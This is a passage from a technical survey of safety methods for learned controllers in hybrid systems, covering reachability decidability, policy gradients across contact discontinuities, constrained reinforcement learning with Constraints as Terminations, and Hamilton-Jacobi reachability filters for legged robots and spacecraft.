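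*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* gives an algorithm that decides reachability for some rectangular automata, in which each variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval. For example, the water in a tank may fall at 2 to 4 cm/s in one mode and rise at 1 to 3 cm/s in another. The automaton must never compare two variables with different rate intervals, and it must be initialised, meaning that it gives a variable a new value whenever that variable's interval changes. The algorithm translates the automaton into a timed automaton, whose variables are all clocks that run at rate 1. If either condition is relaxed, reachability becomes undecidable. It is undecidable even for timed automata with a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause.

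In the proof, the automaton simulates a two-counter machine, a simple program that works with two whole numbers but can carry out any computation. The automaton reaches a certain state if and only if the program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether a program halts for all programs. A real variable can store an arbitrarily large counter, for instance by representing $n$ as $2^{-n}$. No physical machine has that precision, but the model that the verifier analyzes does.

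*On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that a fixed time limit makes reachability decidable for rectangular automata whose rates are never negative, even if they are not initialised. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that this problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases require an enormous amount of computation.

| Class of hybrid automaton | Time | Is reachability decidable? |
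|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | unlimited | yes |
| Initialised rectangular automata without comparisons between variables | unlimited | yes |
| Timed automata with one stopwatch | unlimited | no |
| Rectangular automata with non-negative rates | bounded | yes |
| Rectangular automata with rates of both signs, not initialised | bounded | no |

Machines run by learned controllers lie outside the decidable classes. Even the sliding mass does not fit, because its distance changes at a rate that is itself a variable. A general method must therefore sometimes fail to answer or settle for an approximation. Proofs about particular systems are still possible, and finding the safe set of the mass took only a few lines of algebra. An earlier paper by Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, also called *Hybrid Automata*, offered procedures that give a correct answer when they stop but may run forever. *Explainable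 Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a practical consequence, which is that a planner's failure to find a plan for a hybrid system does not prove that none exists.

The same limit applies to components that correct a learned controller while it runs. The ideal component would block an action only if it leads to an unavoidable violation. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that computing such a component is undecidable for hybrid systems in general. They suggest either modelling the system in a simpler class, such as one where the discrete behaviour depends only on clocks, or using a component that also blocks some safe actions. One example in their survey lets the learner choose only among control laws that a designer has already shown to be safe however often the learner switches between them.

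## Training across discontinuities: gradients, critics and cost limits

No algorithm can decide the safety of every hybrid system, and many engineers do not attempt a proof. They include safety limits in training and rely on the trained policy to stay within them. Training changes the policy's weights in small steps, and each step needs an estimate of how the expected reward or cost varies with the weights. Impacts and mode switches can make this estimate wrong. They also cause errors in the networks that predict future reward or motion. A limit on average cost gives little protection against a single hard impact.

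### Estimating a gradient across a jump

The policy gradient is the derivative of the expected total reward with respect to the policy's weights. If a simulator can differentiate its own steps, a program can calculate the derivative of each simulated run's total reward with respect to the weights, then average over many runs. This is the pathwise, or first-order, estimate. The zeroth-order estimate needs only the total reward of each run, so it works on a black-box system. It adds random noise to the control inputs and adjusts the weights to favour the inputs that came with high rewards. It underlies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual training algorithm for legged robots.

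Suppose a robot throws a ball at a ledge. The ball arrives at height $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon$ relative to the edge, where $\theta$ is the robot's aim and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The reward is 1 if the ball lands on the ledge and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is

$$F(\theta) = P(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon > 0).$$

With $\theta = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ metres, half of the throws succeed. Aiming 1 cm higher raises the share to 54%, and the exact slope is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}) \approx 3.99$ per metre. The pathwise method differentiates the reward of each throw separately. After a tiny change of aim, a ball that lands 3 cm above the edge would still land on the ledge and a ball that falls short would still miss, so both have derivative 0. The average is therefore 0 however many throws are sampled. The zeroth-order estimate from one throw is the reward times $\varepsilon/\sigma$.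 Its mean is 3.99, and averaging 1,000 throws gives a standard error of about 0.18.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use a step function to show that the pathwise estimate can be biased. They prove that it is correct on average if the cost is continuously differentiable and the dynamics are locally Lipschitz, meaning that one time step can magnify small differences only by a bounded factor. The zeroth-order estimate is correct on average even with jumps. The pathwise bias is hard to notice because all the pathwise samples for the step function are identical, so their measured variance is zero, which would normally indicate a very reliable estimate.

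Many simulators replace a jump with a steep ramp, which removes the bias in theory but often not in practice. If the reward for the throw rises from 0 to 1 over 1 mm, about 0.4% of throws land on the ramp, where the derivative is 1,000 per metre, and the rest give a derivative of 0. The mean derivative is again 3.99. But a batch of 100 throws has a 67% chance of containing none that land on the ramp, and the gradient estimate and its measured variance are then both 0. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. They find it in the smoothed friction models of common simulators, where a narrower ramp makes the friction more realistic but the gradient estimate worse.

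The choice of gradient estimate can change which controller the training finds, as well as how fast it finds it. In one example, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the optimiser adjusts the throw to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Throws that transfer more momentum are also closer to missing the bar. With pathwise gradients, the optimiser adjusted the throw until the ball missed and never recovered, whereas with zeroth-order gradients it settled on a throw with some margin. In another example, a controller trained with pathwise gradients to return balls to a target with a paddle still missed many of them.

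The zeroth-order estimate is noisier on long tasks with many inputs. Suh and colleagues bound its variance by a quantity that grows with the number of time steps times the number of control inputs. When one block pushed another through a soft spring, pathwise gradients gave better results; when the spring was a hundred times stiffer, zeroth-order gradients did. They therefore combine the two as

$$\hat g = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0,$$

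where $\hat g_1$ is the pathwise estimate and $\hat g_0$ the zeroth-order one. Their method, AoBG, picks the weight $\alpha$ that gives the lowest measured variance, but reduces it when the two estimates differ by more than a tolerance allows.

### When variance matters more than bias

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and found that AoBG's tolerance needed separate tuning for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. With small batches, the method often ignored the pathwise estimate altogether. Their replacement, DDCG, uses the pathwise estimate only if

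$$\hat v + \varepsilon_v \ \ge\ 2(1-c)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f]}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\|\overline{\nabla f}\|^2.$$

Here $\hat v$ is the measured variance of the pathwise samples, $\varepsilon_v$ is an allowance for sampling error, $f$ is the total reward, $\overline{\nabla f}$ is the mean pathwise sample, and $c$ is a constant set to 0.3. The test uses the idea that on a smooth function, rewards that vary a lot must come with slopes that vary too. For throws at the sharp ledge, the reward has variance 0.25, so the right side is 35, while the variance on the left is 0. The test fails, so the method uses only the zeroth-order estimate.

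With the 1 mm ramp, a batch fails the test in the same way if no ball hits the ramp. If one ball in 100 hits it, the measured variance jumps to 10,000 and the test passes. Variance weighting then gives the pathwise estimate a weight of only about 0.3%, so the rare large derivative does little harm.

DDCG matched or beat AoBG with the same constant on every task. But on standard simulated robots, Onoda and colleagues found that bias was not the main problem. They made the contacts of a four-legged robot ten times stiffer than usual and those of a one-legged hopper fifty times stiffer. A simpler method worked best. It weights the two estimates by their variances, separately for each time step and control input, and does not test for jumps. AoBG did no better than ordinary variance weighting, even after tuning. The contacts in these simulations have finite stiffness, so the true derivatives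 exist. On tasks with real jumps, such as the paddle, variance weighting alone still stalled.

Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reduce gradient variance at the contact itself in *Bundled Contact Gradients*. They train a humanoid robot in a differentiable simulator with stiff contacts. When a contact force exceeds 400 newtons, more than the robot's weight, the simulator makes ten copies of the current state and shifts the position and velocity of the contacting foot in each, typically by 1 cm and 2 cm/s. It runs the copies under the same control inputs for two control steps, averages their states after each step, and continues from the average. The derivative of the average is the average of the ten derivatives, so a single extreme contact has less influence on the update.

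Contact stiffness during training affected how well the policies transferred to MuJoCo, a widely used robotics simulator. The team trained policies to run, jump, fight and dance, and tested each policy there five times. Policies trained with the softest contact fell in all 20 tests, those with medium stiffness in 16, and those with the stiffest contact in none. With soft contact, the feet sank more than a centimetre deeper into the ground during training than in MuJoCo. The method reached rewards comparable to PPO's with less than a tenth of the simulated experience. The trained policies also ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training, although the evidence is video rather than a count of falls.

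Averaging does not solve the problem of a true jump, as Aditya and colleagues acknowledge. At the sharp ledge, all ten derivatives are zero, so their average is zero too. The method also continues the simulation from an averaged state, which the real dynamics might never produce.

Some jumps come from the controller's own decisions, as when it changes gear or opens a transistor. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2026), in *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients*, treat these separately. One part of their policy gives a probability for each mode, and another proposes a continuous input for each. After the policy has drawn a sequence of modes, the rest of the run is smooth, so the program can differentiate it. For the weights $\kappa$ of the continuous part, the gradient of the expected cost $J$ is

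$$\nabla_\kappa J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\kappa c_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\kappa \log \pi(m_t \mid x_t)\,Q_t\Big],$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $m_t$ the chosen mode and $Q_t$ the expected cost from that step on. The first sum is the pathwise part. The second accounts for the fact that a different continuous input leads to different later states, in which the policy may choose different modes. Together they give an unbiased estimate.

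They tested this on switched linear systems with two or eight modes. The typical PPO run failed to reach the target in the available time when there were more than 24 continuous inputs, whereas with 48 their method came within 5% of the best result. They also prove that the second sum shrinks as the choice of modes approaches the best one for the given continuous inputs. Dropping that sum improved the results on the switched systems, because it had become mostly noise.

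The method needs a differentiable simulator that can replay the same random disturbances under different policies. Once the modes are fixed, the dynamics must also be continuous in the state. The method therefore suits a gearbox or a converter that switches on command, but not a foot whose velocity changes abruptly when it strikes the ground.

### Why value functions have kinks and jumps

The critic approximates the value function, which gives the expected future reward or cost from each state. Contact makes this function non-smooth, even if the gradient estimates are perfect. In the example of the sliding mass and the paddle, let the cost be 1 if the mass leaves the paddle faster than 4 m/s and 0 otherwise. From distance $d$ and speed $v$, full braking avoids the cost exactly when $v^2 \le 9.77 + 4d$. The lowest achievable cost therefore jumps from 0 to 1 across the curve $v^2 = 9.77 + 4d$,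 which is the boundary of the safe set. If the cost is instead the amount by which the mass exceeds the speed limit, the value function is continuous but has a kink at this boundary.

In the robot that Banjanin and Burden simulated, the kinks and jumps arise instead from the order in which its feet touch or leave the ground. Even where the value function is smooth, an impact can make it very steep. Its gradient just before an impact is the transposed saltation matrix times its gradient just after. If the later cost depends on velocity, the critic therefore has to reproduce very steep slopes before gentle impacts, and these slopes grow without bound as the contact approaches grazing.

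A smooth network is continuous, so when it approximates a step from 0 to 1, it is wrong by at least about one half somewhere near the step. More training data can narrow the region of large error but cannot remove it. In a cost critic, this region lies along the boundary of the safe set, where accuracy matters most for control.

The error may also make unsafe states appear safe. When the mass reaches the paddle, its highest safe speed is 3.125 m/s. Suppose the critic's slope is at most 5 per m/s, and the training data contain nine times as many safe speeds as unsafe ones, spread evenly on each side of this boundary. The least-squares fit predicts a cost of 0.25 at the boundary and reaches 0.5 only at 3.175 m/s. The predicted cost at 3.17 m/s therefore implies that the mass is more likely safe than not, but the mass leaves the paddle at 4.04 m/s and breaks the limit. A well-trained policy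 rarely visits unsafe states, so data from its own runs tend to have this imbalance.

### Learned models of contact

Some methods learn a model of the dynamics to predict what the machine will do. A smooth network has the same difficulty here. For example, the ball's velocity is −4.43 m/s just before it hits the floor and +3.54 m/s just after. A network that passes smoothly from one to the other predicts velocities in between, such as −0.44 m/s halfway, which the real ball never has near the floor. A check on impact speed that relies on this prediction would classify a hard impact as gentle.

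Several remedies build events into the model's structure. One trains a separate network for each mode, but the designer may not know how many modes there are, and the number of ways to assign the data to modes grows very quickly. Another learns the guard and the reset map and simulates each event explicitly. *Embedding Hybrid Systems into Continuous Latent Vector Fields* (Teng, Liu and Sreenath, 2026) found that one such method was too ill-conditioned to train on any of the paper's five test systems.

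Their own method changes the coordinates so that the jump disappears. An encoder network $f$ maps each state to a point in a space with more dimensions, called the latent space. It should map the states just before and just after a reset to the same point, and their velocities to the same velocity:

$$f(x) = f(r(x)), \qquad Df(x)\,V(x) = Df(r(x))\,V(r(x)) \qquad \text{for } x \text{ on the guard},$$

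where $r$ is the reset map and $V$ the velocity during flow. A second network learns the continuous motion in the latent space, and a decoder converts the result back into ordinary states.

A small example shows how an embedding can remove jumps. A point moves from 0 to 1 at speed 1, jumps to 2, moves to 3 at speed 2, and jumps back to 0. Bending the two intervals into half-ellipses and joining their ends makes a closed loop, which the point can follow without any jump in position or velocity. Teng and colleagues prove that such an embedding exists for an $n$-dimensional system whenever the latent space has more than $2n$ dimensions. The theorem requires trajectories to cross the guard at an angle, which excludes grazing. It also requires an invertible reset map, which excludes a ball that lands without bouncing, because many states before the landing lead to the same state after it. The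 proof does not cover guards with corners, such as those where two feet land together.

For a three-link walker, the method had a mean squared error of 0.095, compared with 0.275 for a network that learned the motion directly in the original coordinates. It also predicted the motion of a ball bouncing between walls for 7.5 seconds after training on segments of at most 2 seconds, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.52.

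These are average errors, but a safety argument needs a bound on the largest error near the guard. The embedding does not provide one, because the encoder still maps two different states to the same point wherever it joins them. The decoder has to jump between those states, and a continuous decoder will again produce states in between. Teng and colleagues suggest separate decoder networks for different regions or step functions inside the decoder, which would make the jump sharper.

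### Limits on expected cost

The standard way to limit expected cost in reinforcement learning is a constrained Markov decision process. With a budget $D_i$ for each cost $c_i$, training solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(x_t,u_t)\Big] \le D_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Lagrangian methods turn each budget into a price. They subtract $\nu_i$ times the expected cost from the reward and adjust the price after each round of training:

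$$\nu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \nu_i + \eta\,(C_i - D_i)\big),$$

where $C_i$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ a step size. If the policy exceeds a budget, the price rises until the policy gives up some reward to reduce the cost. The price reacts only after the policy has overspent, so training may swing between cautious and reckless policies. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, note that these methods are often unstable because they are sensitive to their settings.

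A policy that meets its cost budget exactly may still be dangerous. Suppose that a gripper must not press harder than 20 newtons, that the cost of each time step is the number of newtons above this limit, and that the budget is an average total of 100 per run, without discounting. A policy meets this budget if it presses 0.5 newtons too hard for 200 steps per run, if it strikes the object once per run with 120 newtons, or if it stays within the limit in nine runs out of ten but strikes once with 1,020 newtons in the tenth. By Markov's inequality, the budget implies only that an excess of 1,000 newtons or more occurs in at most 10% of runs.

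A smaller budget tightens this bound, but training must then estimate the cost of events it rarely observes. If a violent impact happens once in a million runs, a batch of 4,096 runs has a 99.6% chance of containing none. Discounting also gives late impacts less weight. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and 50 decisions per second, an impact 10 seconds into a run counts 8% as much as one at the start.

Chane-Sane and colleagues limit how often the policy breaks a constraint, rather than by how much, by replacing the cost with 1 when $c_i > 0$ and 0 otherwise. This stops a policy from offsetting a violation with good behaviour at other times, but it ignores severity. The gripper that strikes once with 120 newtons now has a cost of 1, while the one that presses slightly too hard has a cost of 200. The new cost is also a step function, so its pathwise derivative is zero almost everywhere, as with the ball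 and the ledge, and training has to estimate the cost's gradient from sampled runs.

### Constraints as Terminations

Constraints as Terminations (CaT) is the training method that Chane-Sane and colleagues built on this idea. A violation removes a share of all the reward that the policy could still earn:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_k)\Big) r_t\Big], \qquad \delta = \max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\Big).$$

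Here $c_i^+$ is the amount of the violation, or zero if there is none, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the largest share of future reward that constraint $i$ can remove. The scale $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest violation in each batch, which makes forces, speeds and angles comparable. The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, and only the reward shrinks. If a robot receives a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted future reward is about 100, so a violation with $\delta = 0.25$ removes about 25.

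The team trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, under more than 60 constraint terms. The limits on knee and body collisions and on foot forces were hard constraints, with $p^{\max} = 1$. Most others, including those on joint torque and speed, were soft, and their $p^{\max}$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore before these limits tightened. On uneven ground, the team switched off the constraints that only governed walking style.

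In simulation on flat ground, the policy exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for an earlier penalty method, and earned about 15% more reward. The team had to make some constraints soft, because the robot earned no reward when all of them were hard. With the trained policy, the real robot climbed stairs, a slope and a high platform. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position, which the system used to work out the height of the known terrain around it.

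At 50 decisions per second, violating a limit on 0.5% of steps means one violation every four seconds on average. That may be acceptable for a torque limit set well below what the motors can take, but it would not be acceptable if a single violation would break the machine.

The formula for $\delta$ also works poorly when impacts are rare and violent. Suppose the scale for a force constraint is 10 newtons, and the running average gives the newest batch a weight of 5%. One impact that exceeds the limit by 1,000 newtons raises the scale to 59.5. An ordinary violation of 10 newtons then has only about a sixth of its previous effect, and the violent impact is penalized no more than a violation of 59.5 newtons would be, because $\delta$ cannot exceed $p^{\max}$. The penalty also depends on how much future reward the policy can lose. A robot that is already certain to fall can expect little further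 reward, so it has little incentive to fall gently.

### One scale across several contact phases

The scale caused a more systematic problem for Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They train one policy for a simulated spacecraft that approaches a tumbling piece of debris, presses it between two robot arms and stops its rotation. They chose CaT because a cost budget would let the policy exceed the force limit at impact and compensate afterwards.

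While the arms hold the debris, the spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 m/s, but during the approach it has to move at about 0.1 m/s. If the tight limit applies throughout, the approach violates it by about 0.09 m/s in every batch, and this becomes the scale. A drift of 0.01 m/s above the limit during capture then gives

$$\delta = 0.25 \times \frac{0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.03,$$

so the constraint has almost no effect in the phase for which the designers wrote it.

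They fix this with two constraints. A loose limit of 0.08 m/s applies all the time, and the tight limit applies only while the arms touch the debris. The tight constraint now has its own scale, set only by violations during contact, and the same drift gives $\delta \approx 0.5$. The separate scale accounts for a factor of nine in this increase, and a higher $p^{\max}$ accounts for a factor of two.

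With this change and a few others, the policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 random trials. The team also tested a single constraint that kept one scale while its limit switched from loose to tight at contact. Success fell to 23.8%, although the spacecraft reached and grasped the debris in every trial. It failed mostly because it could not hold itself and the debris still enough afterwards. A walking robot could have the same problem if its foot-speed limit has one scale for both swing and stance.

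The policy kept some limits much better than others, especially when the debris tumbled faster than in training:

| Maximum initial tumbling rate per axis | 0.25 rad/s (as in training) | 0.45 rad/s | 0.65 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful captures | 99.5% | 95.3% | 79.8% |
| Steps with contact force above 20 N | 0.27% | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| Steps with spacecraft drift above the tight limit | 1.43% | 13.10% | 28.72% |
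| Steps with spacecraft rotation above the tight limit | 2.99% | 18.71% | 37.65% |
| Collisions between debris and spacecraft body | none | none | none |

At a rate of 0.27%, the contact force exceeds its limit in about four of the 1,500 steps in each run. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues report that this happens during first contact, when a large force could damage the debris or push it away. The peak force averaged 14.6 newtons with a standard deviation of 4.3, so the limit of 20 is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. All of these results come from simulation, and the paper states that the method gives no worst-case guarantee.

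### The case for training with soft limits

These methods remain popular because they work on machines too complicated for most proofs. CaT needs only a simulator that detects when the robot breaks a limit, not equations of motion, guards or reset maps. It handled more than 60 constraint terms on Solo-12, and adding it to an existing training program takes a few lines of code. Training took about one hour on a single graphics processor for flat ground and ten hours for difficult terrain. The finished policy runs 50 times a second on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, without solving an optimisation problem while the robot moves.

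Soft limits can also work alongside stronger methods. A safety filter has less to correct when the policy seldom approaches its limits, and researchers who build shields use penalty-trained policies as a baseline. The spacecraft study also includes one restriction that does not depend on training. It multiplies the arm commands by a factor that is almost zero at a distance, so the arms cannot reach out early and pull the debris in.

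Engineers can also test the finished policy statistically. If 1,000 independent runs produce no collisions, they can say with 95% confidence that the collision probability is at most 0.3%. To lower that bound to 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 runs without a collision. The spacecraft simulator could complete that many runs in roughly an hour and a half at the speed of the original training, but the bound would hold only for the simulator's model of contact and the range of debris tested.

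## Computing the safe set backward through jumps, and planning ahead across modes

A policy trained with soft limits may still break them. But if engineers know the machine's equations of motion, guards and reset maps, they can compute its safe set before it runs by working backward from failure. While it runs, they can search for a plan that ends in a state already known to be safe. They can use either result to supervise a learned controller without analysing its network.

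### Safety as a game

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats control as a game. The controller chooses the input $u$ to keep the system out of a failure set. An opponent chooses a disturbance $d$ within stated bounds, such as wind or model error, to force the system in. Let $l(x)$ be positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it, like the distance to an obstacle. If both players do their best from state $x$ at time $t$ until a final time $T$, the smallest value that $l$ takes along the way is

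$$V(x,t) = \min_{\gamma}\,\max_{u(\cdot)}\,\min_{s\in[t,T]} l(x(s)),$$

where $\gamma$ is the opponent's strategy. As Borquez, Peng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions*, the opponent can react to the current input but cannot foresee later ones. The states with $V \le 0$ form the backward reachable tube of the failure set, from which the opponent can force a failure before $T$. All other states are safe until $T$.

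For a smooth system $\dot x = f(x,u,d)$, the value function solves a variational inequality:

$$\min\Big\{\, l(x) - V,\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{d}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

The second term is the rate at which $V$ changes along the trajectory under optimal play. It is usually zero, because optimal play by both players doesn't change the outcome of the game. The first term keeps $V$ from exceeding $l$, since the worst moment may be the present one. At every state and time, one term is zero and the other is not negative. A program solves the inequality backward from $T$, and if $V$ stops changing as the horizon grows, the result covers all future time. At kinks, where $V$ has no gradient, the theory uses viscosity solutions, a weaker kind of solution that doesn't require a gradient.

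### One value function per mode

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026) uses one value function $V_i$ for each mode $i$. Each mode has a domain $S_i$ in which it can operate. Inside the domain, the controller may choose a controlled transition, as when a spacecraft fires its thrusters. When the state leaves the domain, the system must take a forced transition, as when a foot strikes the ground. Either kind of transition from mode $i$ to mode $j$ may apply a reset map $R_{ij}$.

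They state their theorem for reaching a goal, and swapping the roles of control and disturbance gives the version for avoiding failure. Inside $S_i$, it reads

$$\min\Big\{\, l - V_i,\ \max\Big[\max_j V_j(R_{ij}(x),t) - V_i,\ \ \frac{\partial V_i}{\partial t} + \max_u\min_d \nabla V_i\cdot f_i\Big]\Big\} = 0,$$

and outside $S_i$ it reads

$$V_i(x,t) = \max_k V_k(R_{ik}(x),t).$$

The inner maximum in the first line lets the controller choose the better of switching and staying. The second line has no option to stay, so a state's value depends entirely on where the reset sends it. If an adversary or chance determines the forced transition, the maximum over $k$ becomes a minimum.

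For the sliding mass and the paddle, the calculation fits on a few lines. Let $l$ be 4 minus the speed, so that $V$ is the smallest margin below the speed limit. After the impact the mass can brake, so its margin is smallest just as it leaves the paddle. The forced transition carries that margin back through the reset, which gives $V = 4 - (0.8v + 1.5) = 2.5 - 0.8v$ for a mass that hits the paddle at speed $v$. Full braking over a distance $d$ reduces $v$ to $\sqrt{v^2 - 4d}$. For a mass that cannot stop in time, the value is therefore

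$$V(d,v) = \min\big\{\,4 - v,\ \ 2.5 - 0.8\sqrt{v^2 - 4d}\,\big\}.$$

Setting the second term to zero recovers the earlier boundary of the safe set, $v^2 = 9.77 + 4d$. The value also measures how large a violation will be. At 1 metre and 3.9 m/s, the value is −0.18 because the mass will exceed the limit by 0.18 m/s even with full braking.

This value function has a discontinuity as well as kinks. A mass that starts at 1 m/s and stops just short of the paddle has a value of 3. If it barely touches the paddle instead, the paddle pushes it away at 1.5 m/s and its value is 2.5. Both states are safe here because their values are positive, but in another system a grazing contact could separate safe states from unsafe ones.

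### Working backward on a grid

Few systems allow such a calculation by hand, so Borquez and colleagues compute the value functions on a grid. For avoiding failure, the steps are:

1. Set $V_i = l$ at every grid point in every mode.
2. Go back by a short time $\delta$ and add $\delta\,\max_u\min_d \nabla V_i\cdot f_i$ to each value, with the gradient estimated from neighbouring grid points.
3. At grid points inside $S_i$, raise $V_i$ to the best value available through a controlled transition if that is higher, then lower it to $l$ if it exceeds $l$.
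4. At grid points outside $S_i$, replace $V_i$ with the best value available through a forced transition.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the computation covers the whole horizon.

The earlier paper illustrates the method with a robot dog that moves along a line towards a goal beyond a table. It walks at 3 m/s but gets stuck if it walks into the table, while it can crawl underneath at 1 m/s. Without switching, the walking gait reaches the goal only from the far side of the table. With switching, the computed set for a 3-second horizon extends 7 metres back from the goal, which matches one second of walking, one of crawling and another of walking. The program computes where to change gait rather than taking those points as input. The computation used 301 grid points in each of three modes and took about 12 seconds on a laptop processor.

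Older methods finish a reachability computation in every mode, pass the results through the transitions between modes, and repeat until the results stop changing. For a one-legged jumping robot, on a grid of about 700,000 points, this took 15.6 minutes, while the new method took 7.5.

The algorithm approximates the exact value function described by the theorem. Borquez and colleagues acknowledge that it may not finish for some hybrid systems, because reachability is undecidable for such systems in general. The algorithm's finite time step avoids Zeno behaviour but makes the result somewhat less accurate.

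### A filter that can also change the mode

Once the value functions have converged, they can supervise any controller. The hybrid least-restrictive filter of Borquez and colleagues first checks the mode switch that the controller proposes. If the state after the switch and its reset has a value of at least zero, the filter allows the switch. Otherwise it takes the transition with the highest value, which may mean staying in the current mode. It then checks the continuous input in the resulting mode:

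$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{nom}} & \text{if } V > 0,\\ u^* & \text{if } V = 0,\end{cases}$$

where $u^*$ is the input that maximises $\min_d \nabla V\cdot f$.

They prove that this filter makes the safe set forward invariant for any controller it supervises, learned or not. If the current state is safe, at least one available transition leads to a safe state, because the value function takes the best value over those transitions. An earlier result for smooth systems guarantees safety during the continuous motion that follows. The proof requires the exact, converged value function, a correct model of the modes and resets, disturbances within their bounds, and a controller that has access to the current state.

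The filter does not intervene until full braking is needed to keep the system safe. If the sliding mass coasts at 3.5 m/s, the filter starts braking fully when the mass is 0.62 metres from the paddle. A barrier filter with $h = 9.77 + 4d - v^2$ and $\alpha = 20$ would start braking gently at 0.80 metres. Intervening late gives the learned controller more freedom, but a filter that acts only at sampling times again needs a margin, here above $V = 0$.

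In one simulation, a jumping robot with a half-metre leg faced obstacles taller than the leg. One nominal controller pushed it straight ahead along the ground, and another made it hop too low. The robot has no control in flight, so the filter had to secure a safe landing before take-off. The filter turned both motions into jumps that cleared the obstacles. In another simulation, a spacecraft had thrusters that fire for 60 seconds and then need 300 seconds to cool down, and its nominal controller never used them. From both starting states shown, the filter switched the thrusters on early enough to avoid the obstacles. Each query took less than 0.2 milliseconds. These individual trajectories illustrate the method but don't show how often it fails.

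### Reaching a goal without failing on the way

A filter can keep a robot safe by never letting it get anywhere. Borquez and colleagues therefore also compute a reach-avoid tube, which contains the states from which the system can reach a goal within the time limit without entering the failure set first. Let $g$ be zero or negative in the goal. The cost of a trajectory is

$$\min_{s\in[t,T]}\ \max\Big\{g(x(s)),\ \max_{r\in[t,s]} -l(x(r))\Big\},$$

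which is negative only if the system gets inside the goal at some time $s$ and stays out of the failure set until then. The controller now minimises this cost, and the disturbance maximises it. At each step back in time, the algorithm replaces the value $W$ inside a mode's domain with $\max\{-l, \min\{g, W\}\}$ and then with the lowest value available through a transition, if that is lower. The order matters. A state in the failure set counts as successful if a reset would carry it to a successful state, so a designer should check that no reset does this.

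They tested the method on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, on a course with weave poles, a slope, an overhang and slippery ground. Each gait was a mode. The four continuous states were the torso's two horizontal coordinates, its heading and its forward speed. With a grid of 980,000 points and a horizon of 90 seconds, the advance computation took about seven hours. Each decision on the robot then took about a millisecond. A separate controller moved the legs, and the team used both a conventional one and one trained by reinforcement learning.

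The model contains no footfalls. Any difference between the torso's commanded and actual motion counts as part of the disturbance, which the designers bounded at 0.5 m/s. The guarantee for the learned leg controller therefore depends entirely on that bound.

In simulation, Borquez and colleagues pushed the robot with disturbances of different sizes and compared their planner with three that look only a short way ahead. They ran 100 trials per planner and disturbance level. The table gives the share of the runs that reached the goal in which the robot touched no obstacle:

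| Planner | No disturbance | 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid tube | 100% | 99% | 81% |
| Predictive control, 2.5 s ahead | 99% | 84% | 48% |
| The same with barrier constraints | 100% | 90% | 44% |
| Sampling-based planner, 0.4 s ahead | 2% | 17% | 15% |

The barrier constraints helped little because the program could relax them when it found no solution. With an added disturbance of 0.4 m/s, the reach-avoid planner failed in about one run in five, although the bound was 0.5 m/s. Borquez and colleagues attribute these failures to the leg controller's tracking errors, which could push the total disturbance above the bound. In these collisions, the robot entered the obstacles by 4.8 centimetres on average, less than the 10-centimetre grid spacing.

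On the real robot, both leg controllers completed all ten trials without a collision, even though people pushed and dragged the robot. In one run, someone pulled it back towards the overhang, and the planner returned it to the crawling gait. Ten successes are limited evidence, because they are consistent with a collision probability of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The system also needed the whole course specified in advance and relied on motion-capture cameras for the robot's position.

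### From grids to neural networks

The cost of the algorithm grows as

$$O\!\left(\frac{T\,N^2 M^{n}}{\delta}\right)$$

for $N$ modes, $n$ continuous states and $M$ grid points per state. With 100 points per state and four bytes per value, one mode with four states needs 0.4 gigabytes and one with six states needs 4 terabytes. The joints of the small robot Solo-12 alone contribute 24 states. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit of grids at six dimensions. Modes add to the cost, and the 81 contact combinations of a four-footed robot would multiply the work by up to 6,561.

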